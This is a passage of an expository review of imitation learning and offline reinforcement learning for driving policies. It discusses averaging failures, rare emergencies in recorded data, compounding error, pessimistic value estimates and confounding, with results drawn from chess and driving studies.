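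Voting also can't produce an action that nobody took. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Abreu and colleagues tested whether a copy could go further by combining knowledge from different people. Each question needed two facts known to different simulated experts, so no expert could answer it alone. Their model got 34% right, against 20% for a simple guessing rule, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. So a copy can sometimes combine what different people know, at least with facts. A driving equivalent would be to combine one driver's early braking with another's well-judged swerve, which is harder because braking and swerving affect each other through the tyres.

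### Averaging two good actions can produce a bad one

Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane, with room to pass on both sides. Half of the recorded drivers avoid it by turning the wheel 30 degrees to the left, and the other half by turning it 30 degrees to the right. A policy trained to minimise the squared difference from the recorded angle will learn to predict the mean, which is zero, and will drive straight into the obstacle.

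If half of drivers swerve 30 degrees left around an obstacle and half swerve 30 degrees right, training to minimise squared error favours steering straight into it. Predicting zero gives an error of 30² = 900 every time. Predicting 30 degrees left gives zero error half the time and 60² = 3,600 the other half, for an average of 1,800, and predicting 30 degrees right gives the same average. A majority doesn't fix the problem: if 60% of drivers go left, the mean, which minimises squared error, is only 6 degrees left.

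Averaging works well when people react the same way and differ only in degree. If all the drivers swerve left, at angles scattered around 30 degrees, the mean is close to 30 and the scatter disappears. The table compares the rules on these hypothetical cases.

| What the drivers did | Sampling | Voting | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best action 60% of the time, with scattered errors | Best action 60% of the time | Best action every time | Depends on where the errors fall |
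| 89% braked, 11% chose the better option of steering | Brakes 89% of the time | Always brakes | Brakes and steers a little |
| Half swerved left, half right | Left or right at random | Either side, as it is a tie | Straight on |
| All swerved left by different amounts | One driver's amount, at random | The commonest amount | The mean amount |

Designers can avoid the left-right problem by having the policy predict a probability for each of many separate actions. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) do this for the time a player takes over a move. Their model divides thinking time into one-second steps and predicts a probability for each. Players answer some moves at once and think for a long time about others, so the mean thinking time can be one that few players take.

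### What happens to a late reaction

A copy keeps a delay that all the drivers share, whichever of the three rules it uses. Suppose ten drivers face the same oncoming car and start to brake at intervals of 0.1 seconds, the first after 1.0 seconds and the last after 1.9. Until the first of them brakes, all ten recordings show a driver carrying on as before, so sampling, voting and averaging all result in carrying on. The policy could have braked in that time, but it has no example of anyone doing so.

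After that, voting can even make the reaction slower. Suppose the policy chooses again every tenth of a second, and one of its inputs is whether the car is already braking. At 1.2 seconds, eight of the drivers have not yet braked and only one of them is about to, so "carry on" wins by seven to one. It keeps winning until 1.8 seconds, when two drivers are left and the vote is tied. The policy therefore reacts about as late as the slowest drivers, although the average driver braked at 1.45 seconds. Voting once on the whole manoeuvre, by choosing a single time to start braking, avoids this delay, but the policy still can't start before the fastest driver.

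Removing a delay common to the human examples means changing the data. *Improving While Deployed* (2026), from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, does this with recordings of people taking over from a driving system. These takeovers often come too late, and some are unnecessary. The researchers moved the human corrections earlier. Because an earlier correction isn't always better, they trained a separate model to score the results and used the better-scoring versions as new training examples. In closed-loop tests on reconstructed real scenes, the retrained system had the highest overall success rate, ahead of both the original system and one that imitated the takeovers directly.

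### Copying a person who has more time

Some human errors come from haste, and a copy may be able to avoid some of them. The best evidence comes from Dziwniel and Lu's main experiment. Maia never learned how people play in a hurry, because its designers had removed moves made with under 30 seconds left. Dziwniel and Lu kept such moves and trained two nearly identical models on 1.8 billion chess positions from Lichess. One model received the time on both players' clocks, the game's time limits and the time taken over the last eight moves, while the other received zeros instead.

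Both models were tested on games from May 2026. A position counted as critical if the player had less than 5% of the starting time left, which is under nine seconds in a three-minute game. Human players in critical positions took 1.2 seconds per move on average. Their moves also got worse, with the average loss compared with Stockfish's best move rising from 60 to 136 hundredths of a pawn.

The clock-aware model reproduced this decline almost exactly, with an average loss in critical positions only 1.4 hundredths above the human figure. The model without a clock played better than humans in critical positions, by 14.9 hundredths, and worse than them when players had plenty of time. It could not distinguish hurried positions from unhurried ones, so it learned a blend of both.

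Dziwniel and Lu then took positions in which the player really had been short of time, and gave the clock-aware model false readings that showed a comfortable clock and an unhurried pace. The board stayed the same. In the critical positions, the blunder rates were:

| Who chose the move | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| Human players | 11.6% |
| Clock-aware model with the real clock | 11.4% |
| Model without a clock | 9.5% |
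| Clock-aware model with a comfortable clock | 9.0% |

Changing the clock readings alone cut the model's blunders from 11.4% to 9.0%. The model had learned how people play when they have time, and could apply that to positions it would normally play as if hurried. This method comes close to what the same person would do with time to think, and it needs no reward or expert to label the right moves.

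The improvement is modest, since almost four fifths of the blunders remain. Some of these boards are probably difficult, perhaps because earlier hurried moves had spoiled the position. On a separate, more representative sample, the model blundered 5.2% of the time with a full clock. Nobody gave the real players more time on the critical boards, so we don't know whether they would have blundered 9.0% of the time. The blunder rates come from a single training run of each model.

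Dziwniel and Lu sampled their models' moves, so voting would probably remove more of the blunders. Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, built another clock-aware copy of human players and found that its most likely move is a blunder less often than the moves people actually make. Tarun Kumar S partly attributes this to training, in which rare blunders carry little weight. Choosing the most likely move seems the better explanation, since Dziwniel and Lu's clock-aware model, which sampled its moves, came within 0.2 percentage points of the human blunder rate.

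A copy may also be capable of much better choices than its usual behaviour suggests. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a version of Maia that takes the player's rating as an input, in positions where it blundered at its lowest rating setting but found the best move at higher ones. From the model's internal state, simple classifiers could detect 172 features of the board, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96% accuracy. Accuracy barely changed between the novice and expert settings.

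Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a move. On new positions at the lowest settings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the layer only on the model's internal states at its highest setting, the share still reached 80.0%. So the novice setting left the model's knowledge of these features in place and mostly changed how the model used it. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers picked positions that the model could already solve at a higher setting. They also trained a separate last layer for each feature, and these layers did much worse on positions that depended on other features.

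Both chess results depend on data labelled with how much time each player had and how strong each player was, which let the models learn how these affected play. A driving data set could include similar labels, such as whether the driver was watching the road or had a good safety record. A policy trained on it could then copy attentive drivers even in scenes where most recorded drivers had looked away.

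The effect of having time to think is harder to separate out in driving than in chess. A chess clock is independent of the board, so players meet similar positions with and without time to spare. In driving, the time pressure is part of the scene. An oncoming car 56 metres away, closing at 100 km/h, leaves any driver two seconds, and no road recording shows what a driver would do in that scene with a minute to decide. Widening the gap would give the driver more time, but it may also change the best action. A simulator that pauses while a person decides could provide the missing examples. Without them, a policy has to extrapolate from scenes that were never urgent to what a driver would choose in an emergency with time to think. Its training data also contains far fewer crashes than a chess model's contains blunders.

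## Why recordings of ordinary driving contain few emergencies

The 100-Car study, an early US project that recorded everyday driving, covered about 2 million miles and 43,000 hours. *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022) lists 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes in those recordings, or one near-crash for every 57 hours of driving. Near-crashes were rarer in the larger SHRP2 study, the source of the rear-end events described earlier. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) gives about 7,000 in 34.5 million miles, or one per 4,900 miles, compared with one per 2,600 in the 100-Car study.

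If each of the 828 events in the 100-Car study lasted five seconds, together they would fill 69 minutes, or about one second in every 37,000 recorded. Behaviour cloning gives every recorded moment the same weight, so predicting emergency actions badly adds very little to a policy's training loss. A policy that gives the drivers' emergency actions a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5 can offset the added loss by raising the probability of every ordinary action by about 0.02%.

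A system trained on these recordings may therefore not learn human emergency reflexes. It would still learn everyday habits, such as rolling through stop signs or following too closely. This could be dangerous, because the system would follow as closely as people do without the hard braking that sometimes prevents a crash.

Emergencies make up a small share of ordinary driving, but a large fleet still records many of them. At the SHRP2 rate, a billion miles would contain about 200,000 near-crashes, which developers could pick out and train on more often. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search at Waymo. Automatic filters selected 6,888 miles of unusual situations from 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. The share of emergencies is probably smaller still, because the selected miles include construction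 zones and furniture in the road.

### How small mistakes grow

Small mistakes can also take a cloned policy into situations that the recorded drivers never faced, a problem called compounding error. Suppose the drivers all kept close to the centre of their lane. The policy steers slightly wrong and ends up 20 centimetres to one side, where it has few examples to copy. Its next mistake is larger and takes it half a metre off centre, where it has none.

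We can work out how bad it can get. Say that the policy makes a mistake with probability at most ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations that the drivers recorded. The drive lasts *T* steps, and in the worst case the policy never recovers from its first mistake. A first mistake at step *t* then spoils that step and all the later ones, *T* − *t* + 1 in total. Adding up the possibilities gives

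expected bad steps ≤ ε × [*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1] = ε*T*(*T* + 1) ÷ 2

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved an upper bound on the expected number of bad steps that grows with the square of the driving time. It is usually written as ε*T*², where ε is the error rate per step and *T* is the number of steps. For a policy that acts ten times a second and errs once in 10,000 steps, the bound is 1 bad step in ten seconds but 36 in a minute.

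Corrective data show a policy how to recover from a mistake. If the policy always recovers within a second, each mistake spoils at most ten steps, and the expected number of spoiled steps in a minute of driving falls from 18 to about 0.6. That number then grows in proportion to driving time. DAgger, which uses expert labels, is one way to collect such data.

The quadratic bound treats each action as right or wrong, which suits chess moves. But a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a copy is almost never exactly right. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in such cases errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, a one-centimetre error that grows by 10% at each step reaches 7 centimetres after 20 steps and 1.2 metres after 50.

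Their result holds even when the expert acts smoothly and the system damps out disturbances on its own, provided that the copy is also a smooth policy with little or no randomness, and any randomness is simple. In the proof, the recordings fit two different systems, and the actions that steady one destabilise the other. The recordings don't show which system the learner is controlling, so it cannot both match the expert and be guaranteed to stay stable. The same limit applies to offline reinforcement learning, because the limit depends on the policy's form, not on the training method.

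This result covers worst cases and doesn't measure how fast errors grow in real cars. The proof assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions, whereas engineers know a lot about how a car responds to steering. Simchowitz and colleagues also show ways round the problem, including collecting more spread-out demonstrations and action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at once. In their simulations, chunks of four or eight actions reduced the build-up of error. In an emergency, however, a car that commits to eight actions a tenth of a second apart cannot respond to anything new for up to 0.8 seconds, about as long as a human driver takes to react.

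Compounding error takes time to build up, so it mostly explains how a policy that copies human drivers causes its own emergencies. If an oncoming car drifts over the line two seconds before a collision, a policy that acts ten times a second has only 20 steps left. Its main difficulty is that its training data didn't include this situation.

### When the driver knew something the sensors did not record

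Some recorded emergencies teach a system the wrong reaction because the driver and the sensors had different information. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem, known as the imitation gap. The gap does harm when the driver's best action is not the best one given what the system can observe. In one of the paper's examples, a car learns from drivers in clear weather and then has to drive in fog. The recorded drivers never needed to slow down for fog, so the car has no example of it.

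Missing sound causes a similar problem. Suppose the recordings have no sound, and in 1,000 scenes that look identical to the sensors, drivers braked only in the ten where they heard a horn. A system that samples from the drivers' recorded responses will brake in 1% of such scenes, whether or not a horn sounds, and one that always picks the most common response will never brake.

Sensors may also detect something the driver missed. A roof sensor might pick up a child behind a parked car before the driver could see the child. The recording then shows both the child and the car continuing at full speed, and a system trained to copy the driver learns that people drive on in that situation. A driver who was looking at a phone leaves the same kind of record, unless another camera was filming the driver's eyes.

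Grislain and colleagues tested the gap in a simulator built on recorded traffic by limiting what a cloned policy could observe. The policy collided in 22.2% of scenarios when it could observe the whole recorded scene, and in 24.3% when it could observe only what lay within four metres. That increase is surprisingly small for such a short range, so most of these collisions probably had other causes. Adding a penalty for collisions and for leaving the road, which a later section covers, reduced the 22.2% only to 21.2%. The test doesn't show how much the gap matters in real cars, because even the full scene lacked whatever the human driver had heard.

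### ChauffeurNet and the limits of more data

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a Waymo study, tested whether a large amount of good driving was enough to train a driving policy. The training data held about 30 million examples of expert driving, equal to 60 days without a break. At the rate in the 100-Car study, 60 days would include about 25 near-crashes. The data contained no real collisions.

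The resulting policy could follow a lane and stop at red lights, but it struggled with anything less routine. Bansal and colleagues therefore made up some mistakes for it to learn from. They took recorded paths, shifted the car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then drew a smooth path back. Some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road, and the researchers added penalties for both. Finally, they switched off the imitation objective in a random half of the training examples, so that the penalties had more influence. They tested each version in 20 simulated variations of each situation:

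| Version of the policy | Got past a parked car | Recovered after starting off course |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of recorded driving | 20% | 0% |
| With altered paths added | 55% | 50% |
| With penalties as well | 40% | 50% |
| With imitation also switched off half the time | 90% | 100% |

With only 20 variations, the drop from 55% to 40% amounts to three runs and may be due to chance. The improvement from the first row to the last is too large to dismiss as chance. However, when the final version came up behind a slow car, it slowed down correctly in 85% of runs, compared with 95% for the version with only altered paths, partly because it sometimes tried to squeeze past.

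Bansal and colleagues also found that a policy trained to copy human drivers can learn the wrong cue for braking. If it receives the car's recent motion as an input, it may learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car is already slowing down. This works in the recordings because the human driver has always begun to brake, but when the policy is driving, nobody starts the braking. The same shortcut would be disastrous in an emergency. To discourage it, the researchers hid the past motion in half of the training examples.

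The plain copy nevertheless matched recorded paths more closely than the final version did, so anyone choosing between them by comparison with recordings would have picked the worse driver. The tests also left out emergencies in which another road user does something unexpected, and a policy that has learned to correct its own drift may not have learned how to respond to those.

### What copies do in staged near-crashes

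Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, built a closed-loop test for emergencies. They started from 14 real drives in nuScenes, a public driving data set, and used a neural network to redraw the camera images with another vehicle in the car's way. The vehicle was standing in the lane, approaching head-on after drifting across, or crossing from the side. If the car did not react, it would crash after about four seconds. The planner, which chooses the car's path, received new images after every move. The researchers ran each scenario 100 times with small changes.

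They tested two planners, UniAD and VAD, that learn mainly by imitation. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that used the planners' own detections and braked if anything lay in a narrow corridor ahead within two seconds' travel. The table shows how often each crashed.

| System | Standing vehicle | Oncoming vehicle | Crossing vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, path as learned | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
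| UniAD, path as learned | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| VAD, with a collision-avoiding correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| UniAD, with the same kind of correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| Braking rule, with UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |

The learned paths showed almost no reaction to the danger. Poor detection does not explain this, because both planners usually detected the other vehicle, and the braking rule avoided most standing vehicles using the same detections. The rule could not avoid the oncoming vehicle, which required steering, but it reduced the speed of the impact.

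These results support the idea that systems trained to copy human drivers often have no emergency reflex to learn from. Surprised drivers mostly brake, and a system that had learned their reflex would have braked too. However, nuScenes consists of 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each, or less than six hours of driving. At the 100-Car rate, that much driving would contain an average of about 0.1 near-crashes. The test shows what happens when a planner has seen essentially no emergencies, and we may learn little from it about a planner trained on millions of hours.

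Newer planners do better but have a similar weakness. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) ran two of them through the same test. SparseDrive crashed in 28.0% of cases and DiffusionDrive in 37.5%. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its crashes.

Seyam and colleagues then created emergencies aimed at each planner's weak points. They made a copy of the planner's decision-making part that worked from a simple overhead map, which let them calculate how another car would have to move to hit it. For each attack, a geometric program searched for the escape path that left the most room. They discarded the 15% of attacks that left no escape after a one-second reaction delay, turned 50 of the others into realistic video, and retrained the planner with the escape paths as the right answers. For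 comparison, they also retrained it on 50 scenes of other kinds. The crash rates were:

| Scenes added to the training | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recoveries from the car's own drift | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Close passes, with a recorded driver who does not react | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Scripted standing and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Attacks designed against that planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

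Training the planners to correct the car's own drift helped only a little, so ChauffeurNet's altered paths would probably not have been enough here. Training on fifty well-chosen emergencies roughly halved the crash rate without making ordinary driving much worse. Still, one retrained planner crashed in about one case in eight and the other in about one in five, and they had the most trouble with oncoming vehicles.

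Collisions are also common in simulations of busy real traffic. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a driving model without emergency braking caused a collision in 35 of 150 closed-loop scenes.

### A copy that knows how to brake but doesn't choose to

*BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) tested driving models on real dashcam videos of 100 collisions and near-misses, each cut at the last moment when the driver could still have avoided the danger. The model then had to plan the next few seconds. For 89 of the incidents, there was also an earlier clip from the same drive, before the hazard appeared. To pass one of these pairs, a model had to avoid the hazard in the later clip without braking or swerving hard in the earlier one. Constant hard braking avoids 98 of the 100 incidents but passes only 6.7% of the pairs.

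The researchers' own model proposes six possible paths. When it ranked them by how likely a human driver was to take them, it passed 20% of the pairs. The researchers then trained a separate part of the model to favour safe paths in risky scenes, leaving the six paths unchanged, and the model passed 39%. This means the model was already proposing a suitable path in at least 39% of the pairs, presumably because ordinary driving includes plenty of firm braking. It had not learned from the recordings when to choose that path.

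Goldshmidt and colleagues attribute this to the imitation objective, which does not account for whether the recorded driver crashed. The recorded drivers passed 45% of the pairs, but that figure depends mainly on how many near-misses the researchers included, so it does not measure human skill. The test was also open-loop, meaning the other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the model planned.

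### Whose reflex the missing data would teach

Developers can fill the gap in several ways, and their choice determines whose behaviour the system learns. Searching recordings for near-misses comes closest to copying human reflexes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues on statistical grounds that crashes are so rare and random that near-misses provide much of the usable information. A near-miss usually shows a reaction that worked, so the drivers involved are better models than a random sample of drivers. However, some of them were just lucky, and a system trained on near-misses will learn from them too.

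Waymo's collection of mined recordings mixes manual and autonomous driving, so a policy trained on it partly learns the reactions of Waymo's earlier software. For part of the collection, Xu and colleagues also asked experts to score three possible paths from 0 to 10. The experts had unlimited time to study the scene, so their scores reflect what a person would choose with time to think. The researchers use the scores to evaluate driving models, but similar scores could also serve as training data.

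A policy trained on synthetic emergencies learns the reactions of whoever or whatever solves them. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) generated about 300 near-crashes in a simulator and used a rule-based program to solve them. Before retraining, the policy crashed in every scenario set aside for testing. After more training on ordinary driving it crashed in 57% of them, and after training that included the generated emergencies, in 29%. The program could predict the other vehicles' movements accurately because it had information about them that the policy lacked. This creates a new imitation gap, since the policy has to copy reactions without all the information behind them.

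In *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field*, Du, Acerbo and colleagues (2022) used a mathematical model of a driver instead. The simulated driver adjusts its speed to keep perceived risk below a set level. Designers can make it more cautious or aggressive by changing a few numbers, so a policy trained on its driving learns their idea of a good driver. The method changes only the car's speed along a recorded path, so it can teach earlier braking but not swerving.

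The source of the answers may matter less than the choice of emergencies. Seyam and colleagues retrained DiffusionDrive on the same scripted scenes with three different sets of answers. It crashed in 34.3% of test cases when the answers came from a model trained on recorded driving, 33.1% when the answer was always to brake as hard as possible, and 30.8% when the answers were the geometric escape paths. Keeping the geometric answers but switching from the scripted scenes to attacks aimed at the planner lowered the rate to 19.2%. Each of these scenes had only one dangerous vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists, so braking usually worked. The answers would probably matter more on a crowded street, where a swerve that saves the passengers might hit somebody else.

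Developers could also record skilled drivers on a test track. In the foam-car experiments described earlier, researchers staged a convincing emergency safely, but they could truly surprise each participant only once. The 245 drivers in that study therefore produced 245 emergencies, all of the same type. A professional could repeat the manoeuvre hundreds of times but would then be expecting it, so the recordings would show a practised skill, with better steering and an unrealistically early reaction. Reacting that early might be an advantage for a system that has no foot to move and never looks away, as long as it can also detect the danger that early.

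## Offline reinforcement learning: improving on recorded choices

Offline reinforcement learning uses the same recordings as behaviour cloning but also scores what happened after each action, so a system can learn to prefer the better choices people made. This only works if people made different choices. If every recorded driver braked, the system could not learn from the recordings that steering would have gone better.

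### Joining good parts of different recordings

The central quantity is the value Q(s, a), which is the total reward a system can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and follows its policy from then on. Training repeatedly updates each value from the values one step later. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard rule, which in simplified form is

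Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ × the average, over what may happen next, of the highest Q(s′, a′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next situation, *a′* is any action available there, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. Each update passes information one step back, so a crash at the end of a recording lowers the values of the actions that led to it.

Because the rule uses the highest value at the next step, it can combine parts of different recordings. Suppose two drivers meet an oncoming car, and both slow to 30 km/h beside a free shoulder. The first brakes early and reaches that point without damage, but then stays in the lane and crashes, for a score of −1. The second brakes late and clips a kerb on the way, for a score of −0.3, but then steers onto the shoulder and escapes. Steering from that point led to no further harm, so the point has a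 value of 0. Early braking leads to the same point without damage, so it also has a value of 0, even though the driver who braked early crashed. The trained policy brakes early and then steers, which neither driver did.

Researchers call this stitching. A simpler method, which clones only the best-scoring recordings, would copy the second driver's whole reaction, including the kerb. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of navigation, where a failed journey may still contain part of a successful one. Stitching requires recordings that pass through similar situations. Two emergencies rarely match in every speed and gap, so the result depends on how well the neural network generalises from one to the other.

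### Why untried actions look too good

The network also produces values for actions that nobody took, but these are guesses. Suppose there are ten possible swerves that no driver tried, each with a true value of −0.6. Each estimate is independently and equally likely to be 0.3 too high or too low. The chance that at least one is too high is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. The system will therefore almost certainly choose a swerve with an estimated value of −0.3 over braking, which has a true value of −0.4.

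The update rule then passes the inflated value back to earlier actions, which makes the situations leading up to the swerve look safer than they are. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system would try the swerve, crash in the simulator and correct its estimate, but a system learning only from fixed recordings can't try the swerve, so the error goes uncorrected.

### Pessimism about rare actions

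One cure is to make the estimates deliberately low wherever the data are thin. Conservative Q-learning, the method that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced, adds this term to the quantity that training minimises:

α × (average Q of the actions the policy favours − average Q of the recorded actions)

The term lowers the values of actions that look attractive and raises the values of actions that people took. If the policy favours the same actions as people, the two averages cancel. α sets the strength of the effect. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the whole policy is very unlikely to exceed its true value.

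Conservative Q-learning does not count examples, but other methods subtract an explicit penalty that shrinks as examples accumulate. Kumar, Hong and colleagues analyse one in which the penalty falls roughly with the square root of the count. A simplified version is

cautious score = mean score − *c* ÷ √*n*

where *n* is the number of drivers who took the action and *c* is the designer's level of caution. Suppose that in 100 recorded emergencies, 89 drivers brake, with a mean score of −0.4, and 11 steer, with a mean of −0.2. (The proportions match the rear-end recordings described earlier, but the scores are invented.)

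| Caution *c* | Cautious score for braking | Cautious score for steering | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.400 | −0.200 | Steer |
| 1 | −0.506 | −0.502 | Steer, narrowly |
| 1.5 | −0.559 | −0.652 | Brake |

The choice changes when *c* is about 1.02. The recordings and scores are the same in every row, so whether the system does what most people did depends on how cautious the designer is. Statistics alone does not determine the right level of caution. If scores run from −1 for a severe crash to 0 for none, their standard deviation is at most 0.5, so *c* = 1 subtracts at least two standard errors from each mean, which many statisticians would call ordinary caution. More data would make the decision less sensitive to *c*. With ten times as many recordings in the same proportions, the system would choose steering up to a *c* of about 3.2.

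The penalty is also smaller for common actions. If most drivers brake because of a shared bias, braking has the larger sample and so the smaller penalty. An action that nobody took has no sample, so its penalty is effectively unlimited. A pessimistic system is therefore unlikely to brake sooner after the first sign of danger than the quickest recorded driver, unless some drivers happened to be braking already for another reason.

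Too much pessimism can also hide real improvements. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this by using the rewards from several recorded steps at once, which keeps the estimates closer to the true value of the recorded behaviour. They report that the resulting policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as that behaviour, and that their method outperformed earlier single-step methods on a standard benchmark.

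### Staying within the recorded actions

The other main solution is never to estimate the value of an unrecorded action during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, estimate how good a situation is from the recorded actions alone. Their method fits a value V(s) to the Q values of those actions, but weights the errors unevenly. An error gets weight τ if the action is worth more than the current estimate, and 1 − τ if it is worth less.

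In the example, τ = 0.5 gives the ordinary average over the 100 drivers, −0.378. Raising τ to 0.9 gives −0.295, and raising it to 0.99 gives −0.215. As τ approaches 1, the estimate approaches −0.2, the value of the best action that any driver took.

Favouring high scores in this way could reward luck. A driver who carried on and avoided a crash only because the oncoming car turned back would score well despite a poor choice. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore average the outcomes of each action first, and apply the uneven weights only when comparing actions.

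The system then clones the recordings, weighting each recorded action in proportion to exp(β × (Q − V)). At β = 0 this is plain behaviour cloning, and the policy steers 11% of the time. At β = 10 it steers 48% of the time, and at β = 20, 87%. So this method also has a setting that moves the policy from what people usually did towards the best thing any of them did. However, it applies no penalty for a small sample, so if the 11 drivers who steered were lucky as a group, the policy will favour steering more than it should.

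### When the drivers who steered had an easier task

The 11 drivers may also have scored better because they were in less danger. Sarkar and colleagues found that steering was more common among drivers who had been watching the road and had a free lane. If the recordings do not show when each driver noticed the danger, the system will overestimate how much steering helped, because part of the benefit came from noticing early. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome.

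The table splits the same 100 drivers in a way that gives the same overall scores. The numbers are again invented.

| When the driver saw the danger | Braked | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 22 drivers, mean −0.10 | 10 drivers, mean −0.15 |
| Late | 67 drivers, mean −0.50 | 1 driver, mean −0.70 |
| All | 89 drivers, mean −0.40 | 11 drivers, mean −0.20 |

Braking scores better in both groups, yet steering looks better overall because 10 of the 11 drivers who steered had seen the danger early. A system trained on the bottom row would learn to steer. It would do worst when it detected the danger late, scoring −0.70 where braking would have scored −0.50.

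*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) expresses the problem using two probabilities. p(y | x, a) is the probability of outcome *y* among drivers who chose action *a* in the observed situation *x*, while p(y | x, do(a)) is the probability of that outcome if the action were imposed regardless of what the driver knew. Recordings show the first, but choosing a policy requires the second, which recordings generally cannot supply without further assumptions or information.

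A pessimism penalty for small samples does not correct for confounding, because the penalty shrinks as data accumulate but the confounding remains. With 100 times as many recordings and *c* = 1.5, steering would score −0.245 against −0.416 for the alternative, and the system would choose wrongly with more confidence. Behaviour cloning is less exposed to this error, because a copy that samples from the drivers' actions would still steer in 11% of cases, while offline reinforcement learning could learn to steer every time.

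Drivers respond to many things that a data set may leave out. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024) gives the example of road conditions, and *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) gives the example of the tail lights on the car in front. The most direct remedy is to record the hidden cause, for instance with a camera that films the driver's eyes. Where that is impossible, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that use related measurements as stand-ins, though these leave a wider range of possible values. Analysts can also assume a limit on how strong the effect of a hidden cause could be and check whether the ranking still holds. In the example, steering leads by 0.2, so analysts cannot rank the two actions from the data if early warning might account for more than that.

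*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) builds this kind of caution into training. It mentions driving as an application, but its experiments use synthetic and medical data. A system trained in a simulator avoids the problem by trying both manoeuvres itself instead of learning from drivers who had information it lacked, but it depends on the simulator being accurate.

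An automated car may often be an early detector because its sensors monitor the road continuously. The top row of the table would then describe it best, and neither overall average would apply.

### When a score beats imitation

Early comparisons of offline reinforcement learning with cloning gave mixed results, and Kumar, Hong and colleagues set out to explain why. With perfect demonstrations and no assumptions about the task, they found no advantage for either method. Offline reinforcement learning does better when the data contain varied mistakes, tasks are long, or few moments are critical. A moment is critical if only a few actions lead to a good result, as when a robot passes through a narrow doorway. With noisy data that still cover the good actions, the bound on offline reinforcement learning's shortfall grows with the square root of the task's length, rather than with the length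 itself as it does for cloning.

These results are less encouraging for the last two seconds before a crash than for driving as a whole. In the analysis of critical moments, the two methods do equally well at those moments, and the whole gain comes from the easier moments in between. An emergency consists mostly of critical moments and lasts only about 20 decisions. It best meets the condition of variety, since drivers in similar conflicts do different things. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect gains in conflict avoidance, such as slowing down early, than in collision avoidance.

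Kumar, Hong and colleagues tested their conclusions on mazes, Atari games and simulated robots, but not on driving. Tuning greatly affected the results. In one maze, cloning succeeded in 53.2% of attempts. Conservative Q-learning succeeded in 20.8% without tuning and in 55.9% after tuning that used only the recorded data.

### Results in driving

The largest reported gain is in *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025), which compares conservative Q-learning with behaviour cloning on human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Both policies used the same type of network and the same data. The reward favoured progress along the route and penalised discomfort and a time to collision below 2.5 seconds. In closed-loop tests on 1,000 new scenes, the Q-learning policy collided in 4.1% of scenes and the cloned policy in 31.1%. The success rate was 54.4% for Q-learning and 17.3%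 for cloning.

The cloned policy was a weak baseline, since it failed in more than four scenes out of five. In the examples Guillen-Perez shows, it drifted off its path or drove in circles because its errors compounded, not because it responded badly to an emergency. Both policies were also given ten points along the path the human driver went on to take, so the test can't show much about choosing an escape path. In at least 41% of the scenes, conservative Q-learning neither succeeded nor collided, so some of its safety may have come from making little progress.

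In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) make a more careful comparison and find a smaller gain. They trained three policies with the same network on nuPlan, a public collection of recorded driving: a clone, a policy using offline reinforcement learning, and a policy using offline reinforcement learning with an added constraint on interactions. The table gives each policy's score on a set of hard scenes; higher is better.

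| Policy | Other vehicles replay the recording | Other vehicles react |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 78.4 | 68.2 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| With the interaction constraint | 78.3 | 72.9 |

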